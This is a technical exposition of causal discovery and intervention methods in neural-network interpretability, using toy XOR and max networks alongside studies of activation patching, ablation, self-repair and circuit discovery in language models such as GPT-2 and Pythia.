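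If a network computes y = x1 XOR x2 and the graph omits the hidden units, the graph is x1 → y ← x2. When x1 and x2 are independent fair coin flips, y is 1 half the time whatever x1 is, so x1 and y are independent despite the arrow. This independence depends on x2 being 1 in exactly half of the runs. If x2 is 1 in 51% of runs, y is 1 in 51% of the runs where x1 = 0 and in 49% of those where x1 = 1.

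Determinism is harder to remove. The value of h1 determines h2 whatever the probabilities of the four inputs and the weights on the connections to y. So y remains independent of h2 given h1, however large the weight on the connection from h2 to y.

### What a discovery algorithm would conclude

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data. One standard method, the PC algorithm, relies on independence tests. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes the link between any two that are independent. It then deletes links between pairs that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on, taking the conditioning variables from the current neighbours of either member of the pair. Finally, it works out the directions of the remaining links as far as it can.

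Suppose we give the algorithm all five variables of the XOR network, unlimited data and a perfect test. The five variables form ten pairs, so the algorithm starts with ten links.

| Number of variables conditioned on | Links deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | x1–x2, x1–y, x2–y | Fair coins make each pair independent |
| One | h2–y, x1–h2, x2–h2 | h1 fixes h2 |
| Two | x1–h1, x2–h1 | h2 and y together fix h1 |
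| Two | h1–h2, h1–y | x1 and x2 together fix everything |

The algorithm has deleted all ten links. Four of the deletions are correct, because the network has no arrow between those variables, but the other six remove all of the network's arrows. The resulting graph has five unconnected nodes, which would mean that all five variables are independent, even though h1 alone is enough to predict y perfectly.

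This happens if the algorithm updates its list of neighbours only between rounds. If it updates the list after every deletion, two links survive, and the order of the tests determines which two.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a smaller example, the chain X → Y → Z, where Y is a function of X. Y is constant given X, so the algorithm deletes the link between Y and Z. It also deletes the link between X and Z, because X gives no further information about Z once Y is known. Z is left with no links, although it depends on both X and Y.

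Partial correlation, a cruder test of independence that many researchers use, can do better. It detects only linear relationships. In the XOR network, h2 is not a linear function of h1, so part of h2 remains after subtracting its best linear prediction based on h1. That remainder has a partial correlation of −1 with y, so the algorithm correctly keeps the link between h2 and y. It does so only because the test cannot detect that h1 determines h2.

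*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews attempts to adapt discovery methods to data in which some variables determine others. One method, by Scheines and colleagues, removes the deterministic variables and recovers a graph of the rest. In a neural network, this would leave only the inputs. Other methods add tests that detect when some variables determine another, but they recover a graph only up to an equivalence class and don't allow for hidden common causes.

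Merging the units of each layer into one variable removes the deterministic relations within layers but not those between them. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that deterministic relations among the components of a vector can violate faithfulness even when it holds among whole vectors, which suggests treating each layer as one variable. If we merge h1 and h2 into the pair H, the relation between them no longer matters. But x1 and x2 still fix both H and y, so the algorithm still finds H and y independent given the inputs.

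### A summary that no DAG can represent exactly

In the XOR network, one could blame the graph for leaving something out. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, give a case in which no DAG on the chosen variables would do. Let X be a vector of several numbers, let Y be their mean, and let Z be Y plus independent noise. Then:

- X is independent of Z given Y, because someone who knows the mean learns nothing more about Z from the individual numbers.
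- Y is independent of Z given X, because X fixes Y.
- Z is not independent of X and Y taken together.

The proof uses the intersection axiom, which d-separation always obeys. If a graph d-separates X from Z given Y, and Y from Z given X, then it d-separates Z from X and Y together. We can check this directly with three nodes. The independence of X and Z given Y rules out an arrow between X and Z, and the independence of Y and Z given X rules out an arrow between Y and Z. Z would then have no arrows, which contradicts its dependence on X and Y together. The graph X → Y → Z satisfies the Markov condition but does not imply that Y and Z are independent given X.

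The mean could be replaced by any quantity computed from a vector, such as a feature that a researcher reads from a layer's activations. The contradiction arises only if Y captures everything about X that matters for Z. If Z also depended on some other aspect of X, then X and Z would be dependent given Y, and the graph Y ← X → Z could fit. The contradiction therefore arises when a feature captures everything in a layer that matters for some later purpose, which is the kind of feature that interpretability researchers most want to find.

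### D-separation, with a capital D

In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published D-separation, a stronger version of d-separation for graphs in which some variables are functions of their parents. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that it amounts to ordinary d-separation with a larger conditioning set. To form the larger set, one starts with the set C of variables being conditioned on and repeatedly adds every endogenous variable whose parents are all in the set, until there are none left to add. Two variables are D-separated given C if the larger set d-separates them, where a path also counts as blocked if either of its end nodes is in the larger set.

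On Mooij's definition, D-separation covers the example of the mean from Garrabrant and colleagues, although they write that even D-separation does not. Conditioning on X adds Y to the conditioning set, and Y is an end node of the path Y → Z, so the path is blocked. ID-separation, an earlier version that Geiger and Pearl describe, gives the same result, since under it a path is blocked whenever the conditioning set determines any node on the path.

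Garrabrant and colleagues are nevertheless right that D-separation misses some independences, as the XOR network shows. D-separation adds a variable to the set of determined variables only when all its parents are already in the set. The parents of h2 are x1 and x2, and conditioning on h1 adds neither of them, so h2 is not added either and the path h2 → y remains open. But h1 does determine h2, which we can show by reasoning backwards from h1 to the number of inputs that are on, and then forwards to h2.

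No rule that uses only the graph could do this, because which independences hold also depends on the functions. If h1 were ReLU(x1 − x2), the arrows would be the same, but h1 would be 0 whether both inputs were off or both were on. h1 would no longer determine h2, and y would depend on h2 given h1.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore begin with a product instead of a graph. A factored space is a finite set of possible outcomes of the form

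Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ

where each factor Ωᵢ contains the possible values of one independent source of randomness. Every variable is a function of the outcome. A vector and its mean are both such functions, so they can appear in the same model without either needing a place in a graph.

Two coin tosses have the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each coin is a factor. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The first coin has the history {1} and the second {2}, while D, which records whether the coins differ, has the history {1, 2}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common.

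So the two coins are structurally independent of each other, but the first coin and D are not. If both coins are fair, the first coin and D are still statistically independent, for the same reason that x1 and y are in the XOR network. That independence disappears once the second coin is slightly unfair. (Garrabrant and colleagues make the first coin unfair in their version of the example, but this breaks the independence of the second coin and D instead.)

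When we condition on an event C, a set J of factors has to meet two requirements to fix a variable. Among the outcomes in C, the factors in J must determine the variable's value. C must also split into a product,

C = C_J × C_rest

where C_J contains the values that the factors in J take in C, and C_rest those that the remaining factors take. The second requirement ensures that learning C creates no dependence between J and the other factors. The history given C is the smallest J that meets both.

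Let C be the event that the coins match, {00, 11}. The factor {1} fixes the first coin, but C does not split into separate conditions on each coin, because each coin can be 0 or 1 within C, yet only two of the four combinations are in it. The history of the first coin given C is therefore {1, 2}, as is that of the second. These histories overlap, so the coins are structurally dependent given that they match. Conditioning on a collider in a causal graph produces the same kind of dependence, but this derivation uses no arrows.

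X and Y are structurally independent given a variable Z if they satisfy the definition for each value of Z. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is the case if and only if X and Y are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. They also prove that an independence is structural if it still holds after all sufficiently small changes to the factors' probabilities.

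We can give the XOR network a factored space whose factors are x1 and x2. y is constant among the inputs that produce a given value of h1, so no factors are needed to determine it and its history is empty. An empty history overlaps with no other history, so y is structurally independent of h2 given h1. D-separation failed to detect this independence. The independence of x1 and y, however, is not structural.

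One drawback of the model is that it does not place the hidden units of the XOR network before the output. Garrabrant and colleagues define one variable as coming before another in time if its history is a proper subset of the other's, but h1, h2 and y all have the history {x1, x2}. The model also contains no outcome in which h2 has a value that no input produces.

Their method for converting a DAG into a factored space keeps the order, with ancestors before their descendants. It introduces a factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values, so the XOR network has 16 factors: one for each input, four for each hidden unit and six for y. But structural independence among the nodes is then the same as d-separation, so this space loses the additional independences. Neither factored space captures both the order of the calculation and all the independences of the activations.

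Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying their ideas to neural network interpretability, but they do not develop the application. They contrast their approach with causal abstraction, which gives each level of description its own causal model and relates the models by a map. Factored spaces would be hard to apply to a language model, because the theory covers only finite sets of values and needs independent factors. The words of a text are not independent, and if the whole prompt is treated as one factor, two variables can be structurally independent only when at least one of them is constant.

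Causal spaces are another formalism that doesn't begin with a graph. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal space as an ordinary probability space with a collection of causal kernels, which give the probabilities that result from interventions. The observed distribution and the effects of interventions are thus separate parts of the model. A causal space for the XOR network could record both that y is independent of h2 given h1 and that setting h2 changes y. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) adds ways to combine causal spaces and to map one to another, including from a detailed space to a more abstract one.

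### Networks that are graphical models by design

In neural networks whose units are random variables, the graph and the statistics agree much better. In a sigmoid belief network, for example, each unit computes the usual weighted sum z, then takes the value 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and 0 otherwise. The joint distribution is the product of each unit's probability conditional on its parents, so the network is a Bayesian network by definition. A unit can vary even when everything before it stays the same.

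A small change to the XOR network makes the arrow from h2 to y visible in the recorded activations. Suppose random noise flips the value of h2 in 10% of runs, before the network computes y. Among runs with h1 = 1, y is now 1 when h2 is 0 and −1 when h2 is 1. But this is no longer the original network, and adding the noise to a trained network means intervening on it.

A Boltzmann machine also has random binary units, but it has links in place of arrows. Each link has one weight that works in both directions, and the probability of a complete set of values s is proportional to

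exp(∑ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + ∑ bᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over linked pairs and the second over units. A missing link means that two units are independent given all the others. The graph therefore describes a distribution, as a Bayesian network does, but it has no direction from which one could read an order of calculation.

A variational autoencoder combines both kinds of graph. It draws a random vector z from a fixed distribution, and a network called the decoder converts z into the parameters of a distribution over data x, such as images. The graph z → x is a Bayesian network with two nodes. A second network, the encoder, estimates which values of z could have produced a given x. The hidden layers of both networks are usually deterministic, so a graph of the units inside them has the same difficulties as before.

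### Causal discovery on language models

Like the XOR network, language models normally have a deterministic forward pass. Researchers nevertheless applied causal discovery to them in 2025 and 2026, mostly using interpretable concepts rather than individual units as variables.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't use activations. A language model that classifies texts also proposes the relevant concepts, scores each text on them and writes altered versions of the texts. A discovery algorithm then builds a graph that runs from the input text through the concepts to the prediction and may include cycles among the concepts. The paper claims that this graph reflects the model's internal reasoning. But the concept scores are the model's answers to questions about a text, and they need not match any value it computes while classifying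 that text.

Two other papers do work with the model's internal representations. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, extend sparse autoencoders to learn both delayed and simultaneous causal relations among concepts. They report that the method finds meaningful relationships in language-model activations. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) tests a discovery method on stories with a background, a condition and an ending. It takes the correct graph from common sense, with arrows from background to condition and from both to the ending. That graph describes how the parts of a story are related, but a network could represent these relations without computing one part from another. The paper presents the study only as a proof of concept.

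Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) report the most detailed results in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. They used GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, about 355 million parameters) and 300 examples from each of three sets of reasoning questions. For each example, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over the token positions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to represent these averages using 256 features, with exactly 13 active per example.

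For each dataset, a matrix of weights W predicts each of the 64 most frequently active features as a weighted sum of the others. Penalties during fitting kept most weights small and discouraged cycles. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues set selected features to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random feature. The ratio averaged 5.65 for features with many outgoing arrows, 3.38 for features chosen by how much their activations varied, 2.48 for features chosen by the size of their activations, and 1.03 for features chosen at random. The differences were consistent across the three datasets and five random seeds.

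However, Meherab and colleagues calculated these effects from W without rerunning GPT-2. In their formula, setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by the value of i times the weight on the arrow from i to j. A feature with no outgoing arrows therefore has no effect by definition. They report that the random features often had none, so many ratios reached the maximum allowed value of 10. They also fitted and evaluated the graphs on the same examples. The score therefore measures how unevenly the fitted graph distributes its arrows and weights, and would be much the same if GPT-2 worked in an entirely different way.

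The autoencoder may also have created some of the dependences among the features. Exactly 13 features are active at a time, so one can become active only if another becomes inactive, even if the two are unrelated in GPT-2.

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is a simplification and that reasoning probably spans several layers. All 64 features come from the output of layer 12, which GPT-2 computes from layer 11. GPT-2 doesn't compute any part of that output from another part, so none of the features is upstream of another in the network's causal graph. The arrows in W can summarise which features tend to occur together, but they can't be steps in GPT-2's calculation.

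## Changing activations to find causes

Overwriting h2 in the XOR network reveals the arrow from h2 to y, since setting h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1) changes y from 0 to 2. Recording activations could not reveal this arrow, because h1 determines both h2 and y. Researchers also overwrite activations to find causes in language models, often by replacing a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. They call this activation patching, or an interchange intervention.

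### One experiment, step by step

Mueller explains the method using subject–verb agreement as an example. A language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Suppose we want to know whether a particular attention head affects this choice.

1. Run the model on "The managers" and store the head's activation.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which should be negative.
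3. Run the model on "The manager" again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one and let the model recompute everything downstream.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the new logit difference.

A clearly positive result means the plural activation pushes the model towards "are". The two inputs should differ as little as possible, or the stored activation will also carry over differences unrelated to number.

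Suppose the XOR network's original input is (1, 1) and the other input is (0, 1), which gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. Copying only h2 from the other input changes y from 0 to 2. Copying only h1 changes y from 0 to −1, which is further from the other input's output. Copying both is the only way to get y = 1. A component can therefore matter a great deal even if copying it alone doesn't move the output closer to the other input's output.

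### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues distinguish three effects of changing an activation Z from its usual value z to a new value z′. Let u be the input, Y the output, M the other variables, and m(u) their usual values on u.

- Total effect: Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)
- Direct effect: Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)
- Indirect effect: Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u)

To measure the total effect of Z on Y, we change Z and let everything downstream respond. To measure the direct effect, we change Z but freeze the other variables, M, so only the arrow from Z to Y can carry the change. To measure the indirect effect, we leave Z unchanged and give M new values m̃. McGrath and colleagues take m̃ from the run on the other input, whereas Pearl's definition uses the values that M takes when Z is set to z′.

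No variable lies between h2 and y, so setting h2 to 0 on (1, 1) has a total effect of 2, a direct effect of 2 and no indirect effect. The inputs give a more interesting case if we use the graph that names only h2 between them and the output, where y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·h2. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 on the input (1, 1) then has these effects:

| Effect | x1 | h2 | New y | Change from y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
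| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Direct | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Indirect | 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The direct effect has the opposite sign to the total effect. If we add h1 to the graph as a node, the direct effect of x1 becomes 0, because x1 then reaches y only through h1 and h2. The total effect is 1 in both graphs. (The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because y is a sum of two contributions. They need not add up when contributions multiply or saturate.)

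Mueller calls the result of a patching experiment an indirect effect, while McGrath and colleagues call it a total effect. Both names fit, because the result is the part of the effect of changing the input that reaches the output through the component, and it is also the total effect of the component's own activation on the output.

In a transformer, we can calculate direct effects on the logits without a second run. The last residual stream is a sum of layer outputs. The model divides this sum by a measure of its size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to get the logits. If we hold that measure fixed, each layer adds a separate amount to every logit. Only outputs at the last token position directly affect the prediction of the next token, since outputs at earlier positions must pass through attention first.

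### What to put in place of the activation

Researchers often remove a component's contribution, which they call ablation, and must choose what to replace it with. McGrath and colleagues list four options: zero, the component's mean activation, its activation on a noisy version of the input, and its activation on another input drawn from a dataset. They call the last one resample ablation and average its effects over several draws.

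These options can give quite different answers. In the version of the XOR network where the node s = x1 + x2 feeds both hidden units, the input (1, 1) gives s = 2 and y = 0.

| Replacement for s | New value of s | New y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | What if s were 0? |
| Mean over the four inputs | 1 | 1 | What if s had its average value? |
| Value from (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | What if s were as it is on (0, 1)? |
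| Values from all four inputs in turn | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 on average | What happens on average if s comes from a random input? |

Zero ablation makes s look irrelevant, although every route from the inputs to the output runs through it. A value of zero for s still carries information, since it means that both inputs are off, in which case the correct output is also 0. Mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the outputs.

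McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation the most principled option, since every replacement is a value that the component actually takes, whereas a mean may not be. Mueller cites an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which is not on the circle.

But activation values that each occur normally may never occur together. In the XOR network, some inputs give h1 = 2 and others give h2 = 0, but no input gives both. The result y = 2 therefore shows how the formula for y behaves outside the states the network normally reaches.

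Bleher avoids such states by changing the input until the chosen neurons output 0. If the inputs of the XOR network can be any numbers, lowering x1 + x2 from 2 to 1 brings h2 down to 0. It also lowers h1 to 1, so y becomes 1 instead of 2. The network can reach every state along the way, but the experiment no longer isolates the effect of h2. In Bleher's hand-built networks, the method finds links in both directions between first-layer neurons and later ones. A later neuron can't affect an earlier one during a forward pass, so the backward links must reflect the change in input, which affects both neurons.

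The size of an intervention matters as well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, study pairs of statements, one true and one false, and place every replacement value v for an activation on a single scale:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the activations on the two statements, and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus that on the current one. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, λ = 0 moves it to the midpoint, and λ = −1 replaces it with the activation on the other statement. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the current statement and 1 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of −2. If the activations on another pair of statements are 2.2 and 1.8, setting it to zero is a dose of −10. A researcher who ablates with zeros therefore gives the two pairs very different doses, probably without knowing it.

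### Self-repair

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset as prompts, cutting each off before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured effects on the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They calculated the direct effect from the layer's output, and found the total effect by replacing that output with the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts.

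The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer may also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all later layers. In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance.

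Two small models show how this can happen. Let x = u and y = x + f.

- For erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0.
- For self-repair, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

In both models, setting x to 0 has a direct effect of −u and a total effect of 0.

Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it must have at least one other cause. They conjecture that one cause may be that training occasionally breaks a component.

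More recently, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied individual attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three "name-mover" heads that write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

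*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a more extreme case for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Ablating the five heads with the clearest induction behaviour removed only 3.6% of this ability in GPT-2 large and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, but 63.7% in another model, so redundancy varies a great deal between models. Training can also change redundancy. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found, in an initial investigation, that fine-tuning on the names task increased the self-repair of one name-mover head.

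### Does anything switch on?

An intervention leaves every other function in the structural causal model unchanged. A backup head therefore applies the same function as before to a different residual stream, although the term "self-repair" suggests that it detects damage and responds to it. The shape of that function is still unknown. The head's output could stay constant until the change in its input passes some threshold, or it could vary in proportion to any change.

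Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gave these neurons different doses and measured how much 81 downstream components contributed to the verdict. Each contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

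E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant and γ is the slope. For 68 of the components, the slope differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, so they contributed more as the original signal became weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights, because many of them opposed the correct verdict in the intact model. Removing the signal they react to removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

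The lines Ahmad and colleagues fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance depending on the model. A component that stayed flat until some threshold would have produced a bend. However, they acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit too, and they studied only one task in these four models. They chose the components because their output weights were related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

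The measurements of Gong and colleagues are closer to the view of Ahmad and colleagues, even though Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the name movers were removed, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and likewise found that the backups' response increased. Meanwhile, copy suppression, in which heads lower the logit of a token the model is about to repeat, fell towards zero. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backups did not reproduce the response, so the backups must react at least partly to changes that reach them through other components.

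Normalisation is a simpler explanation, but it seems to play only a minor part in these cases. Removing a large contribution makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to this effect. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

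### Redundant causes

Philosophers of causation had met the same problem long before, and call it overdetermination. Let y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1. Setting either a or b to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 makes y = 0. If a cause is something whose removal changes the effect, then neither a nor b causes y to be 1. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it.

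If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, it breaks the bottle before Billy's can. This is an example of preemption, where one cause stops another from operating. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

The difference between the two can depend on which variables the graph names. A ReLU network can compute the maximum as

r = ReLU(b − a)

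y = a + r

With a = b = 1, r is 0 and y is 1. Setting a to 0 raises r to 1, so y stays at 1. This is overdetermination if the graph omits r, but preemption if the graph includes it, because a then prevents b from acting through r. The case with r is also complete self-repair, since setting a to 0 has a direct effect of −1 on y and a total effect of 0.

Mueller argues that tests of single components will systematically miss redundant causes. Some kinds of features may be more redundant than others, in which case the missed components are a biased sample, which is worse than missing a few at random. Mueller says preemption should be easier to deal with, because ordinary ablation finds the active cause, and one can then remove it and look for its backup. This works only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the network above, removing a has no effect on y, so a researcher would have to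 measure direct effects to find a. McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete in practice, so removing the active cause usually still changes the output.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one is detectable. Mueller argues that researchers can still miss weak causes, even though effects in a network vary continuously and a weak cause has a small measurable effect, because they normally keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold.

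Single-component tests can also miss a cause in a chain. In the XOR network with a single switch, h2's value depends on the switch, but the switch has no effect on y. A search that keeps only components that affect the output would therefore discard the switch.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M. An earlier study traced how this model continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with a 4. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but no earlier features that led to it. Mueller repeated the analysis with this feature's activation as the output to explain. The new graph contained features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers, and then into features for increasing sequences. It also contained a feature for numbers in citations, which may only reflect the texts in the dataset. Keeping local causes gives a fuller account, but the graph quickly becomes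 too large to understand.

### Actual causes

In 2015, Halpern proposed a definition of actual cause that handles both kinds of redundancy. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Caus­al Inputs* applies it to network predictions. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X really has the values x, and the outcome really occurs.
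2. Some other values of X would prevent the outcome, if we may also hold some of the remaining variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the example of the maximum, let the outcome be y ≥ 1. If the graph contains only a, b and y, then a and b together are the actual cause, and neither is an actual cause alone. If the graph also contains r, we may hold r at 0 while we set a to 0, and y falls to 0. So a alone is an actual cause and b is not. The answer therefore still depends on the choice of variables, although the definition gives the natural answer in both stories about rocks. We also hold r fixed to measure a direct effect.

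The paper looks for causes among a network's inputs, not its activations. It assumes that the inputs are yes-or-no variables with known causal relations. In its running example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk. High expenses are a cause of this rating without further conditions. Negative cash flow is a cause only if one keeps the applicant's unsecured exposure at its actual value.

A search for all such causes has to consider changing each variable, holding it fixed or leaving it to respond, which gives up to 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. The paper's algorithm rules out many combinations at once by calculating bounds on the network's output. It completed every test with up to 28 variables within three minutes, but never finished in time with 34. Checking the combinations one by one began to fail at 22 variables. Of the completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause,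 so a method that reports only one would usually miss others.

### Removing causes and restoring them

Running the experiment in both directions takes less computation. Noising starts with the original input and replaces activations with those from an altered input. Denoising starts with the altered input and restores activations from the original. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by asking how a component B combines signals from several senders. They distinguish AND gates, OR gates and what they call ADDER gates. The table shows what happens to B when it has two senders, A1 and A2, that are both 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. The last row is an addition to their scheme.

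| How B combines A1 and A2 | Noising A1 | Denoising A1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | B falls from 1 to 0 | B stays at 0 |
| OR | B stays at 1 | B rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER (A1 + A2) | B falls from 2 to 1 | B rises from 0 to 1 |
| XOR | B rises from 0 to 1 | B rises from 0 to 1 |

Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour use only noising, which misses the OR gate, so they tend to leave out redundant connections. Chen and colleagues added denoising, which misses the AND gate instead, to three such methods and tested them on GPT-2 small with three tasks. For a given number of connections, removing those the combined methods selected reduced the model's performance more. The selected connections also varied less across random seeds for the search.

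They then checked the classification by removing one or two connections to the same component. Where they had inferred an OR gate, removing one connection made little difference. This may be the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller had not found, because changing a single connection does not change the other senders' activations. Later layers could also have compensated, however. In the names task, the senders of an OR gate almost always had the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable components.

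Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover XOR gates. As the table shows, both tests detect A1, so the scheme would classify an XOR gate as an ADDER. Yet changing A1 and A2 together would leave B at 0. The classification also depends on keeping about the same number of connections from noising as from denoising. If one list is much longer, some ADDER connections will appear only in that list and be misclassified as AND or OR.

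### Testing components together

The most reliable way to find redundant components is to remove them together, but the number of combinations grows very fast. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. For one prompt and one choice of replacement value, the tests would take roughly the following numbers of forward passes.

| Test | Forward passes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head | 144 | Heads that others can replace |
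| Remove each head, and restore each head | 288 | Combinations such as XOR |
| Remove each other head, with three known heads present and then absent | 284 | Backups for any other heads |
| Remove every pair of heads | 10,296 | Redundancy among three or more heads |
| Remove every possible set of heads | 2 × 10⁴³ | No set of heads |

The third row is Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation. It starts with a set S of components known to matter. Each remaining component's score is the size of the effect of removing it after removing S, minus the size of the effect of removing it from the intact model. A high score marks a possible backup.

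They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always replace the second step. In the network that computes the maximum, let a = 2 and b = 1. Neither small changes to b nor setting it to 0 affects y, so b looks exactly like a unit with no connection to the output. But once we set a to 0, y depends entirely on b.

On the names task in GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, gave about 40%. This is worse than chance, so the method depends on removing the right components first. It also worked less well in 12 further tests, where the rank agreement between the scores and directly measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.123.

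Removing many components at once can destroy an ability without showing exactly which components are responsible. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identifies a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing this group destroys 97.1% of the induction ability, while removing an equal number of the remaining heads destroys 2.9%. However, removing another set, chosen to match the group's distribution across layers, still destroys 90.5%, even though it shares only 222 heads with the group.

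## Circuits and attribution graphs

A researcher can use patching to find which components of a network matter for a behaviour. Showing how those components fit together also requires the arrows between them, and there are far too many arrows to inspect. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 in GPT-2 small when the nodes are attention heads and MLPs. There are so many partly because each head has separate inputs for its query, keys and values. The query comes from the current position, and the keys come from the current and earlier positions. Together they determine how much attention each position gets, and the head then copies the values accordingly.

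Two main methods produce a smaller graph. Circuit discovery keeps some of the network's own arrows and overwrites the values the others carry. An attribution graph describes how the network processes one prompt, using nodes learned by a second network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph that is "causally responsible" for a behaviour. The meaning of "causally responsible" depends on what the researcher does to the rest of the graph.

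### How a search algorithm finds a circuit

Conmy and colleagues noticed that several teams had followed much the same procedure by hand, and they automated its longest step, the fourth below.

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a metric.
2. Choose the nodes and draw the computational graph.
3. Choose replacement values, usually the activations from altered prompts that don't produce the behaviour.
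4. Start at the output and work backwards, testing one arrow at a time. Give the receiving node the replacement value, and remove the arrow permanently if this makes the metric worse by less than a threshold τ.
5. Test what remains, and try to explain what each node does.

They call their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. Its usual metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. If G is the full model, H the current subgraph and H′ the subgraph without the arrow being tested, ACDC removes the arrow when

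D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

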